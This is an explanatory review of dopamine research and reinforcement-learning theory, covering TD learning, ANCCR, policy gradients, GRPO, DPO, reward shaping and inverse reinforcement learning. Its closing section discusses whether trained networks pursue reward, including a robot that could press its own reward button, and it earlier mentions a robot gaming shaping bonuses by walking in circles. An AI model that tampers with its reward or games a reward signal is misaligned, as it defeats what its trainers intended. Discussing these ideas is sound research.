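Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, replied that Qian's mice may have treated odours A and C as partly the same cue. If the mice did not distinguish them at all, then to them the same cue still preceded every reward in the group with announced water, but only half the rewards in the other group. ANCCR would then predict the difference between the groups. As evidence, the researchers cited how unusually quickly the mice learned about C.

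They also tested a prediction of ANCCR that does not depend on Qian's task. When rewards stop following a cue, animals stop responding to it but relearn quickly if the rewards return, so some memory must survive. In ANCCR, the backward association survives because it changes only when a reward arrives. Rewards that come without the cue should therefore erase this association.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues first trained mice with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar water half the time. They then stopped the rewards for A in different ways, later stopped those for B too, and finally restored the original rewards.

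| How the experimenters stopped rewarding A | Relearning about A |
|---|---|
| A alone, without reward | Within a few trials |
| A without reward, mixed with rewarded B | As slow as the first learning, and 40% of mice never relearned |
| A alone for five sessions, then rewarded B on later days | Slower than for B |

Some prediction-error theories explain fast relearning by supposing that the animal treats the unrewarded sessions as a new situation and keeps its old memory for the original one. If so, the last group should have relearned as quickly as the first, since both had the same unrewarded sessions with A. But rewarding B days later still weakened the memory of A. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons during B's rewards in mixed sessions, the mice kept the memory of A and relearned quickly. Neural networks like those of Qian and colleagues did not reproduce the difference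 between the first two groups.

These results support retrospective learning, but they do not fit easily with the explanation from generalization. If mice treat two cues as one, rewards after B should protect the memory of A. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues found some protection, since mice in the mixed sessions took longer to stop responding to A. They argue that the mice eventually learned to tell the tones apart. Qian's mice had less reason to tell A and C apart, because both led to water equally often. This is plausible, but nobody predicted before seeing the data how much the mice would generalize. Repeating Qian's experiment with a light in place of odour C would help distinguish generalization from discounting. If generalization protected the response to A, the light should protect it less, because it is very different from an odour. If discounting explains the result, a light with the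 same timing should work as well as the odour did.

### What each theory leaves unexplained

No single TD model has accounted for all of these findings. The versions that help explain ramps, spacing, late omission dips and free rewards each change a different part of the theory, and it is unclear whether the changes would work together. The lasting effect of later rewards on the memory of tone A is also a problem, because standard TD learning does not predict a change in the value of an absent cue.

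ANCCR does not explain why ramps fade with long training on a track. Floeder and colleagues suggest that animals may lengthen their memory traces as the task becomes familiar, but they call this speculative, and the ramps in their tone experiment stayed stable over eight days. Ramps also occur when animals time an action without any changing external cue, which ANCCR can explain only if internal states can take the place of such cues. ANCCR also has no rule for how far animals generalize, and Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues concede that neither it nor theories based on prediction errors naturally account for this.

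The pure value account fits the evidence worst, because it explains neither the brief spikes after jumps nor the absence of ramps when trials are far apart. The evidence for TD learning and the evidence for ANCCR still come largely from different laboratories. Vijay Namboodiri's group produced the main experiments for ANCCR, while Naoshige Uchida co-authored the corridor study, the report of a gradual backward shift and the experiment with free rewards.

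## Action preferences and what they reveal about reward

In most of the models described so far, the prediction error corrects an estimate of value. It can also train a policy directly, by making the learner more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. A policy trained this way stores a number for each action in each state, and the actions it takes most often have the largest numbers. These numbers are usually a poor measure of how much reward an action brings, even though they look like values.

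### From preferences to probabilities

Sutton and Barto call these numbers action preferences. A preference h(s,a) can be any number, and a formula called the softmax turns the preferences in a state into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(h(s,a)) / [sum of exp(h(s,b)) over every action b]

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probabilities depend only on the differences between preferences. Adding 1,000 to every preference in a state multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. With two actions, a gap of 1 makes the favoured action about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Language models choose tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same way. At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

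Suppose a learner can press one of two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives 0. Both preferences start at 0, so the learner presses each lever half the time. After each press it compares the reward r with a baseline b and changes both preferences:

- Lever pressed: h ← h + α(r − b)(1 − π)
- Other lever: h ← h − α(r − b)π

In each line, π is the probability of the lever whose preference is changing. Let the baseline be 0.5 and the step size α be 0.4. If the learner presses A, A's preference rises by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 and B's falls by 0.1. The two preferences now differ by 0.2, which raises the probability of pressing A from 0.5 to 0.55.

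The next table continues the example, assuming that every update has its average size.

| Presses | Preference for A | Preference for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 2.14 | −2.14 | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | 3.34 | −3.34 | 0.999 |

The preferences never stop changing, and in the long run each tenfold increase in practice adds about 1.15 to the preference for A. A learner that estimated action values would instead settle at values of 1 and 0. If it chose actions by applying a softmax to those values, it would press A only 73% of the time, however long it trained.

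The size of a preference therefore depends on both the rewards and how long the learner has trained. If A gave a reward of 101 and B gave 100, with a baseline of 100.5, every number in the table would be the same.

Preferences can differ between actions that are equally good on average. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a learner walks along a corridor of three squares that it cannot tell apart, and in the middle square "left" moves it right and "right" moves it left. It loses one point per step. A learner that chooses right 95% of the time loses more than 44 points on average, and one that chooses left 95% of the time loses more than 82. The best policy is to choose right about 59% of the time, which loses only 11.6. Under that policy, the preference for right is about 0.35 higher than the preference for left, although the two actions must be equally good on average across the squares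 the learner visits. If they weren't, the learner could do better by choosing one of them more often.

### Deriving the update

The lever rule comes from calculus. Let q(x) be the average reward for action x. The learner's average reward is then

J = Σ π(x)q(x)

A small increase in h(a) raises the probability of a at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action x at the rate π(x)π(a). Adding up the effects on J gives

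∂J/∂h(a) = π(a)q(a) − π(a) Σ π(x)q(x) = π(a)[q(a) − J]

The bracketed term is the action's advantage, which is how much more reward the action yields than the policy's average. The learner increases its reward fastest by changing each action's preference in proportion to that action's probability times its advantage.

The learner doesn't know q, but it can try an action and use the reward it gets. Averaged over all the actions the learner might choose, the lever rule changes h(a) by

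απ(a)[(q(a) − b) − Σ π(x)(q(x) − b)] = απ(a)[q(a) − J]

The baseline cancels out of the average update because the probabilities add up to 1, but it can have a large effect on individual updates. The table shows how the first press changes the preference for A.

| Baseline | If the learner presses A | If the learner presses B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
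| 1,000 | −199.8 | +200 | +0.1 |

With a baseline of 1,000, the learner becomes far less likely to repeat an action that was just rewarded, even though the average update is correct. Such swings in action preference would ruin learning in practice, but a baseline near the average reward keeps them small.

With many states, changing the policy also changes which states the learner visits, and the learner usually can't calculate that effect. The policy gradient theorem shows that it doesn't need to:

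∇J ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ [Q(s,a) − b(s)] ∇π(a|s)

Here μ(s) is how often the policy visits state s, and ∇ means the rate of change with respect to each of the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. The baseline can differ from state to state, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. Reward affects only the size and direction of the updates, and the policy need not receive it as an input. (Whether a trained policy nevertheless comes to pursue reward is a separate question.)

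### The TD error as an estimate of advantage

A natural baseline is the state's value, V(s), which turns the bracket into the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that this choice makes the updates vary almost as little as possible. The learner doesn't know the advantage, but it can estimate it with the temporal-difference (TD) error. Suppose the learner has the correct values for its current policy. After it takes action a in state s, the average TD error is

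average of [r + γV(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

The first step holds because Q(s,a) is defined as the average of r + γV(s′) after taking action a in state s. A single error may still differ from the advantage because the reward and next state can vary by chance.

When the rat turned at random in the maze, its TD errors of +1.3 and −1.3 averaged to zero. Its values therefore needed no correction, but its policy could still improve a great deal.

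The effect of a wrong value estimate depends on which state it belongs to. An error in V(junction) shifts the TD errors for both turns equally, so it only changes the baseline. But an error in V(corridor) affects only the right turn. If the rat values the corridor at 1 instead of 4, the TD error is 0.9 − 2.3 = −1.4 for turning right and still −1.3 for turning left. On average, the rat will then learn to turn left, which is the worse choice.

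### Actors, critics and groups

An actor–critic system combines the two kinds of learning. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values. In the simplest version, each step works as follows:

1. The actor chooses an action a in state s, using its preferences.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a new state s′.
3. The critic computes the TD error, δ, and uses it to correct V(s).
4. The actor raises its preference for a if δ is positive and lowers it if δ is negative, following the lever rule with δ in place of r − b.

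The same reward prediction error trains both the actor and the critic, and some researchers think that dopamine does this in the brain. After training, the actor can choose actions without the critic.

The one-step error relies heavily on the critic's estimate for the next state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues reduce this dependence by adding up later errors with shrinking weights:

A estimate = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

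Here λ plays the same role as in the eligibility traces described earlier. With λ at 1, the estimate is correct on average no matter how inaccurate the critic is. The researchers used this method to train neural networks to make simulated two-legged robots run and stand up from the ground after the equivalent of one to two weeks of practice.

The critic for a large language model is often another large network, but group-relative methods don't use a critic. The best known of these methods is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a grader or an automatic check gives each a reward. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the original version, divides by the group's standard deviation. It uses the result as the advantage of every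 token in that answer.

| Rewards for four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The group average estimates the prompt's value under the current policy, but the program uses it only for this comparison. The rewards produce no update for a prompt that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a reward of 10 for a correct answer has the same effect as a reward of 1. Because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, the method can't identify which step of a solution was the mistake, whereas a critic that estimated values partway through the answer could.

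### When preferences do encode value

Preferences have a definite relation to value if training penalizes the policy for straying from a reference policy, π_ref. Developers often do this to keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own choices. The learner then maximizes

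average reward − τ × KL divergence

where the temperature τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy is uniform, this amounts to rewarding entropy, or randomness.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help. With one state, this means that r(a) − τ log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) must be the same for every action. Call that common number V. Rearranging gives

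log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) = (r(a) − V)/τ

When there are many states, Q(s,a) replaces r(a), and the right-hand side is the advantage divided by the temperature. With an entropy bonus, log π(a|s) itself equals the advantage divided by the temperature. In both cases V includes the penalty or bonus, so it isn't just the average of the action values.

In the two-lever example, with a 50/50 reference policy and τ at 0.5, the best policy presses A with probability 0.88, and V is 0.72. For A, log(0.88/0.5) is 0.57, which equals (1 − 0.72)/0.5 apart from rounding. The gap between the preferences stops growing at 2, and multiplying it by τ gives 1, the difference in reward. But rewards of 2 and 0 with τ at 1 would lead to the same policy, so an observer who doesn't know τ can't recover the size of the rewards.

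In this setting, learning values and learning preferences are largely the same. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) proved in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that training a network to predict these penalized action values changes it in the same way as a policy gradient combined with training a critic, if the learner chooses its actions with the policy those values imply.

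The relation holds only at the optimum, though. After one average update with α at 0.4, the gap between the levers is 0.2, so multiplying it by τ gives a reward difference of 0.1 instead of 1. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient for training with an entropy bonus. For each preference, it is proportional to

d(s) × π(a|s) × [Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) − V(s)]

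where d(s) measures how often the policy visits the state, with later visits counting for less. The gradient is zero when the bracket is zero, which is the relation above. But the first two factors make learning slow in states the policy rarely visits and for actions it rarely takes. If training stops early, the preferences may therefore be close to correct for common situations and far off for rare ones.

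### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this relation in reverse. People compare pairs of answers to a prompt and say which they prefer. The older approach first trains a separate reward model to predict their choices, then trains the policy on its rewards with a KL penalty. Both approaches usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

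1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

DPO skips the separate model. For the policy that is best under a KL penalty of strength β (the same quantity as τ), the relation gives

r = β log(π/π_ref) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. So the training program can put β log(π/π_ref), the policy's implicit reward, into the formula for people's choices and adjust the policy until the formula predicts those choices.

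Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in 75% of comparisons. The reward difference is then log 3, or about 1.1. With β at 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by about 11, so training has to multiply the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. This can mean only a small change per token, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If all the change came from answer 1 and it had 100 tokens, each would need to become about 12% more likely on average.

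Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the implicit reward is zero for every answer, whatever people prefer. If training stops when the odds have changed 243-fold, the difference in implicit reward is 0.55, which implies that people will prefer answer 1 only 63% of the time. Training can also overshoot, because when people judge each pair only once, increasing the difference always improves the fit to that judgement. The implicit reward therefore depends partly on when training stops.

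Any policy that gives some probability to every answer is optimal, under the penalty, for its own implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). This holds even if training went badly or the network's weights are random, so computing an implicit reward doesn't show that people's judgements, or any other reward, produced the policy. Implicit rewards also can't be used to compare answers to different prompts, because each prompt has its own unknown constant.

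### What a policy leaves out

A policy depends only on comparisons between actions, so it does not show how good a state is. If both arms of the maze gave the rat ten extra drops of water, and these added the same discounted value to each turn, the rat would turn exactly as before. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best choices unchanged.

A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, where Φ(s) can be any number for each state but must be 0 at the end of an episode. After discounting, the additions over a whole episode sum to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, so they can't change which policy is best. Designers use shaping to give an agent hints before it reaches a distant goal. Other kinds of hint can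 reward unwanted behavior. For example, a robot that earns a bonus for each step toward a goal but loses nothing for stepping away could do well by walking in circles.

In the maze, let Φ be 1 at the junction and 2 in the corridor. The rat turns at random and γ is 0.9.

| | Original reward | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for turning left | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for turning right | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reward at the end of the corridor | 4 | 2 |
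| Value of the junction | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Value of the corridor | 4 | 2 |
| TD error after turning left | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| TD error after turning right | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| TD error at the end of the corridor | 0 | 0 |

Turning left originally gives the larger immediate reward, but with shaping, turning right does. Every value falls by Φ, and the two changes cancel in the TD error:

[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

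So even a perfect record of a learner's TD errors would not identify its rewards. However, the errors with and without shaping match only once the values have shifted, so two learners that start with the same values will have different errors at first. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how to make them match from the beginning. If the learner without shaping starts with each action value higher by Φ(s), the two learners make identical updates after the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under a softmax, or any other rule that uses only differences between values.

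Adding the same bonus c to every reward doesn't change which action is best if the task never ends, because every value rises by c/(1 − γ). But if episodes can end at different times, it can change the best action, because longer episodes include more bonuses. For example, subtracting 3 from the reward for every step in the maze makes turning left worth 1 − 3 = −2 and turning right worth −3 + 0.9 × (4 − 3) = −2.1, so the rat should turn left. A positive bonus can instead favour longer episodes. If the rat received an extra 1 for every step and could wait at the junction, waiting forever would be worth 10, compared with 5.5 for going to the water. Similarly, a fixed bonus for each answer cancels out when the group average is subtracted, but a fixed bonus for each token would favour long answers.

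### Inferring reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer the reward an agent is maximizing from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of this set as a central problem. A rat that always turns right might be getting four drops on the right and one on the left, 400 drops on the right and one on the left, or nothing on the right and a shock on the left. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every policy is then optimal.

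Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about a reward function, given unlimited data. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. Suppose a rat chooses between left and right by a softmax over the best achievable action values, with a temperature of 1. If it turns right 93% of the time, an observer who knows the temperature can work out that right is worth 2.6 more than left. If the rat instead chose perfectly and always turned right, the observer would know only that right is at least as good as left.

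Even with a known temperature, the softmax policy does not determine the reward completely. Potential-based shaping leaves the policy unchanged, and so does any change that preserves the average reward for each action in each state. Suppose an action leads to place X or place Y with equal probability. A reward of 10 at X and 0 at Y gives the same average as 0 at X and 10 at Y, so both produce the same behaviour. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to X, the first reward function gives 10 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that, wherever the effects of an action change, a reward function inferred in the old environment can be arbitrarily wrong in the new one. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, and data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

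These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward into a policy, including any biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The rat that always turns right could fit any of these descriptions:

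| What the rat finds rewarding | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Water | It picks the best action |
| Avoiding water | It picks the worst action |
| Turning right | It picks the largest immediate reward |
| Nothing | It turns right regardless of reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple descriptions doesn't rule out the odd ones. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description has to contain enough information to generate the policy. The descriptions in the last two rows contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible, while a realistic account of a person's values and biases would be longer. The second row reverses both the reward and the planner in the first, which adds almost nothing to the length. The argument is not fully formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming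 language, and a contrived language could make any description short.

Watching an agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem, because each description can be extended to fit the new behaviour. The observer has to assume something about how the agent plans or what it is likely to want. People constantly make such assumptions when they judge one another irrational, and they often agree. Developers of a trained network have other evidence, because they know the learning algorithm and can record the rewards and examine the network's internal activity.

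## Whether dopamine trains values, action preferences or habits

Neuroscientists can't look up the brain's learning algorithm, so they have to infer it from what dopamine follows and what it changes. Suppose a mouse hears a tone, turns left and finds water, and its dopamine neurons fire a burst. The burst could change at least three things:

- **The value of the tone.** The mouse expects more when it hears the tone. The tone should start to trigger dopamine itself, and the mouse should learn other actions that produce it.
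- **The preference for turning left.** The mouse becomes more likely to turn left at the tone, as in the actor of an actor–critic system, but need not expect anything.
- **The habit of turning left.** The mouse becomes more likely to repeat what it did, whether or not water followed.

A single reward prediction error can train both values and preferences. A habit of this kind needs a different signal, the action prediction error, which is the difference between the action taken and how strongly it was predicted in that situation. Let H, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the prediction that the mouse will turn left. If it does turn left, then

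action prediction error = 1 − H

and H rises by α times this error. If it turns right, H falls by αH. With H at 0.5 and α at 0.2, a mouse that keeps turning left has errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.32 and so on. Doubling the water would produce a reward prediction error but leave these numbers alone.

### Bursts that set the speed of learning

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, followed nine thirsty mice from their first trial. In each trial, a half-second tone played, and sweetened water arrived one second after it ended, whatever the mice did. Across 800 trials, the mice got faster at collecting the water, partly by licking in advance and partly by reacting sooner once it came.

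Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the nucleus accumbens over the first 100 trials prepared less for the water by trials 700 to 800 (r = −0.85) and collected it more slowly. If the early responses had trained the tone's value, these mice should have learned more. The early responses also did not predict how strongly dopamine later responded to the tone, and a dopamine response to a cue is the usual sign that the cue has gained value. The correlation comes from only nine mice, however, and those with large responses may have reacted so well to the water itself that they had less need to prepare.

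Coddington and colleagues propose that the mice learned a policy directly, by comparing how long they took to reach the water with how long they expected to take. In their model, dopamine sets how much the mouse learns from this performance error on each trial. It affects the speed of learning but not its direction, much like the learning rate in Pearce and Hall's theory.

A mouse that already licks before the water comes has little room to improve, so chance variation mostly makes it slower than expected, and its performance errors tend to be negative. A mouse that doesn't lick in advance can hardly do worse, so its errors tend to be positive. Under this proposal, extra dopamine should therefore discourage advance licking if it comes on trials with licking, and encourage it on trials without. If dopamine were a positive error, or reinforced whatever the mouse had just done, extra dopamine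 after licking should produce more licking.

To test this, the experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) as the water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. Five mice that received the stimulation only on licking trials ended up licking less at the tone, and six that received it only on the other trials licked more, as expected if dopamine acted as a learning rate. But when four more mice received much stronger and longer stimulation on licking trials, they licked more, as expected if dopamine acted as an error signal.

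The strength of stimulation also mattered when a flash of light preceded it and no water was given. After about 750 trials, ten mice that received stimulation 1.4 times as large as the response to unexpected water showed no dopamine response to the flash. Seven other mice, which received stimulation 5.5 times as large, did respond. Coddington and colleagues note that strong stimulation is common in the field, so some of the evidence that dopamine trains values may come from unnaturally large bursts.

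I would not follow them all the way to a pure learning rate, though.

A learning rate has to act on some other error, but in the 2012 experiment by Kim, Baratta and colleagues, a dopamine burst of about natural size was enough to reinforce an action. The performance error is also estimated in a model from how quickly the mice reached the water, and nobody has recorded it in the brain.

### Rats that work for dopamine

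Another test lets an animal trigger its own dopamine bursts with light. When a reward causes an error, the error shrinks as the prediction improves. Light switches dopamine neurons on directly, so a better prediction should not cancel the burst. *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?* (Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues, 2019) worked out what should happen if each burst acts as a reward prediction error.

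Suppose an action's strength rises by 0.1 times each error. A natural reward worth 0.5 gives errors of 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 and so on, and the strength levels off at 0.5. A stimulated burst that always counts as an error of 0.5 adds 0.05 every time, without limit. Even moderate stimulation should therefore make a rat work harder until it reaches its physical maximum.

The rats had to hold down a lever to earn stimulation, whose strength stayed the same within a trial but varied between trials. At medium strength, nine rats working for optical stimulation worked at a steady rate well below their maximum. Dopamine release continued throughout, but Shizgal and colleagues measured release and behaviour together in only two rats, one of which was working for electrical stimulation.

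In a later paper, *Does phasic dopamine release cause policy updates?*, the same group (Carter, Cossette and colleagues, 2023) again reported stable work rates. They compared the rats with simulated learners and concluded that the bursts acted "more as rewards than RPEs". If so, the light would contribute to r, the reward term in the temporal-difference error, and a learned prediction could offset it. But the rats also worked harder for the light over days and weeks, so a slower effect on their policy remains possible.

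Peter Dayan suggested a way to keep the original theory. As a rat comes to expect the light, dopamine neurons that the light does not reach might fire less, which could cancel the error across the whole population. But their firing can fall so little that many of them might have to stop firing to offset each stimulated neuron.

In the experiment in which light undid blocking, the dopamine burst could have restored learning by acting as an error itself, or by making the food seem better and so creating a real prediction error. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a newer experiment that tested these explanations and found that dopamine generates an error rather than merely raising the perceived value of the reward.

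*Midbrain dopamine activity produces regionally localized decision substrates* (Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that dopamine bursts can create values. Mice chose between actions to obtain VTA stimulation paired with a sound. Neurons in the striatum came to reflect the values of situations and actions, more strongly in the dorsolateral striatum than in the accumbens. The mice were working for the sound rather than for the stimulation itself, so the bursts had apparently made the sound valuable, and its value then guided their choices. Given Coddington's results, it would be useful to know how this effect depends on burst size.

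### Dopamine that follows movement

The best evidence for a habit signal comes from the tail of the striatum, a region near the back that receives input from the auditory cortex. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to poke their noses into a central port and listen to a rapid mixture of tones. The mice earned a reward if they then went to a port on one side when most tones were low and to a port on the other side when most were high.

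In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose at rewards and dipped when they failed to come. In the tail of the striatum, it barely responded to the outcome but rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. It rose with these movements even when the experimenters left out the sound and when mice wandered around an open arena.

A signal for movement alone should have stayed the same as long as the movements did. Several results point instead to an action prediction error:

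- The response shrank as the mice learned which way they would go after each sound, and changes in speed and turning angle did not account for this.
- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound.
- It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, so that the mouse made a practised movement after an unfamiliar cue. White noise in the open arena had no such effect.
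- It did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than usual, or when the expected value of the action changed.

Greenstreet and colleagues stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side as mice made their choice. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose the side opposite the stimulation. This bias did not appear on the stimulated trials themselves, so the stimulation had not simply pushed the mice that way. Stimulation at the outcome had no effect, and the mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received it. Mice were also more likely to repeat a choice, and to follow a similar path, after a larger natural dopamine response in the tail.

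In other cases, dopamine may influence movement more directly, as the licking of Qian's mice suggested. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) found VTA dopamine neurons tuned to forward or backward force, whether or not the reward was predictable. But when Coddington and colleagues boosted dopamine at the tone on random trials, trained mice licked 2.3 times a second with or without the boost.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats. Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026, *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local*) found that destroying the tail's dopamine supply impaired threat avoidance. Greenstreet and colleagues saw dopamine responses to threats in the same mice that showed action prediction errors. They suggest that two genetically distinct groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

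### How reward and repetition work together

A system that learns only to repeat itself cannot discover which port pays. Suppose a mouse turns left with probability p when it hears a tone. The average change in H is then

α[p(1 − H) − (1 − p)H] = α(p − H)

If the habit alone determines behaviour, p equals H, so H does not change on average. A mouse that starts by choosing at random then has no tendency to improve. But if learning from reward raises p to 0.7, H starts to rise from 0.5 toward 0.7, which makes turning left even more likely.

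Greenstreet and colleagues' model combines these two kinds of learning. Reward prediction errors train an actor and a critic, while action prediction errors train a separate, value-free controller that also influences choice. The actor and critic could learn the task without this controller, which could not learn it alone. Adding the controller made the model learn faster, but only after reward had made its choices fairly consistent. Mice that had lost the dopamine supply to the tail of the striatum before training likewise learned more slowly, and their peak performance was lower.

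Control can also pass from the actor to the value-free controller. In the model, the actor's associations fade once reward prediction errors become small. The value-free controller then stores what to do, while the critic still stores how much reward to expect. To look for this change in mice, the experimenters briefly silenced output neurons in the tail at different stages of training. Silencing made no significant difference early on, but began to disrupt choices consistently once the mice were getting more than about 65% right.

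This would explain why habits can outlast the rewards that produced them. In the corresponding part of the monkey brain, learned links between a stimulus and an action last more than 100 days without reinforcement. The mouse experiments by Greenstreet and colleagues did not settle how much action prediction errors contribute to habits in general.

### Different mice, different strategies

Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may carry action prediction errors. Recordings from the dorsolateral striatum in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) complicate that idea. Mice saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for water. Dopamine in this region responded to water at first and later to the patches,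 but wheel movements had almost no effect on it.

Of 40 mice, 30 learned the task, in a median of 19 days. In the first days they ignored where the patch was, and many favoured one side. This early bias predicted their strategy weeks later. Mice that had favoured the right tended to learn to go right when a patch appeared on the right, and left whenever they saw no patch there. Others learned about both patches. Both strategies produced similar accuracy, because only one patch appeared at a time.

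The dopamine responses reflected these strategies. If a mouse uses only the right patch but is correct 80% of the time on both sides, an error based on everything it could use to predict water would be 0.2 when water came after either patch. An error based only on the patch it uses would be 0.2 on the right and 1 on the left. The recordings resembled the second pattern, with small responses to water after the patch a mouse used and large ones after the patch it ignored. Liebana and colleagues call this a partial prediction error.

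Five mice whose dopamine release in this region was inhibited throughout training stayed at about 50% correct but still developed side biases and faster responses. So these biases did not depend on the same dopamine signal as the links between patches and choices.

The experimenters also stimulated dopamine after wrong choices in trained mice that used only one patch. This made the mice less accurate when that patch appeared but did not affect their other choices. Extra water after wrong choices shifted behaviour on all trial types, most of all on the side the mouse had ignored. Dopamine here did not substitute for reward, unlike the bursts in Carter's rats.

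Liebana and colleagues reproduced these results with a small neural network in which each association depends on two successive connections. Each connection changes in proportion to the strength of the other, so an association that starts weak grows slowly, and a small early advantage can determine which patch the network learns about. A network with a single layer of adjustable connections produced only balanced strategies. The model also needed separate errors for separate pathways to explain why stimulation and water had different effects. Its outputs are still estimates of action value, so these results support value learning, but from only some of the available cues.

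### What a choice reveals

If values and habits both influence behaviour, the same choice can have different causes. Suppose the two add up, and a softmax turns each action's total into the probability of choosing it.

| Advantage of left from value | Advantage of left from habit | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% |

A mouse that values both sides equally could still turn left out of habit, as reliably as a mouse that has no habit but expects more reward on the left. The habit may have formed because the left port once gave more reward. Past reward would then partly explain the mouse's preference, even though it no longer expects more on that side.

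Experimenters often test for habits by making a reward less attractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill, and then checking whether the animal still works for it when none is delivered. An animal that continues is not acting on the reward's current value. But a value stored by temporal-difference learning would also stay the same until the animal tasted the devalued reward, so this test can't distinguish an outdated value from a value-free habit. A better test would give two actions the same reward and require the animal to perform one far more often. After enough training, the stored values would be equal, and any remaining preference for the more practised action would have to come from repetition.

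## Whether a trained policy pursues reward

An animal can keep turning left out of habit after it has stopped expecting a reward there. Similarly, training makes rewarded actions more likely in an artificial network, but the network might take them because it predicts reward, because it aims at something that usually came with reward, or because it has a fixed response to the situation. Its behavior looks the same in all three cases until it faces a situation where the rewarded action is not the intended one.

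### Reward as a cause of change

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained policy tries to obtain. His argument has three steps:

1. Reward affects a network by changing its weights.
2. Each update strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded action.
3. Those computations need not have been about reward, so the trained network may aim at something else.

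Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the processing the robot's network is doing at the time, which concerns rubbish, bins and its own arm. Once the robot learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but it would judge that plan with its existing decision-making, which favours getting rubbish into bins. Pressing the button would also train it to press buttons instead of tidying, so a robot that foresaw this would have a reason to leave the button alone.

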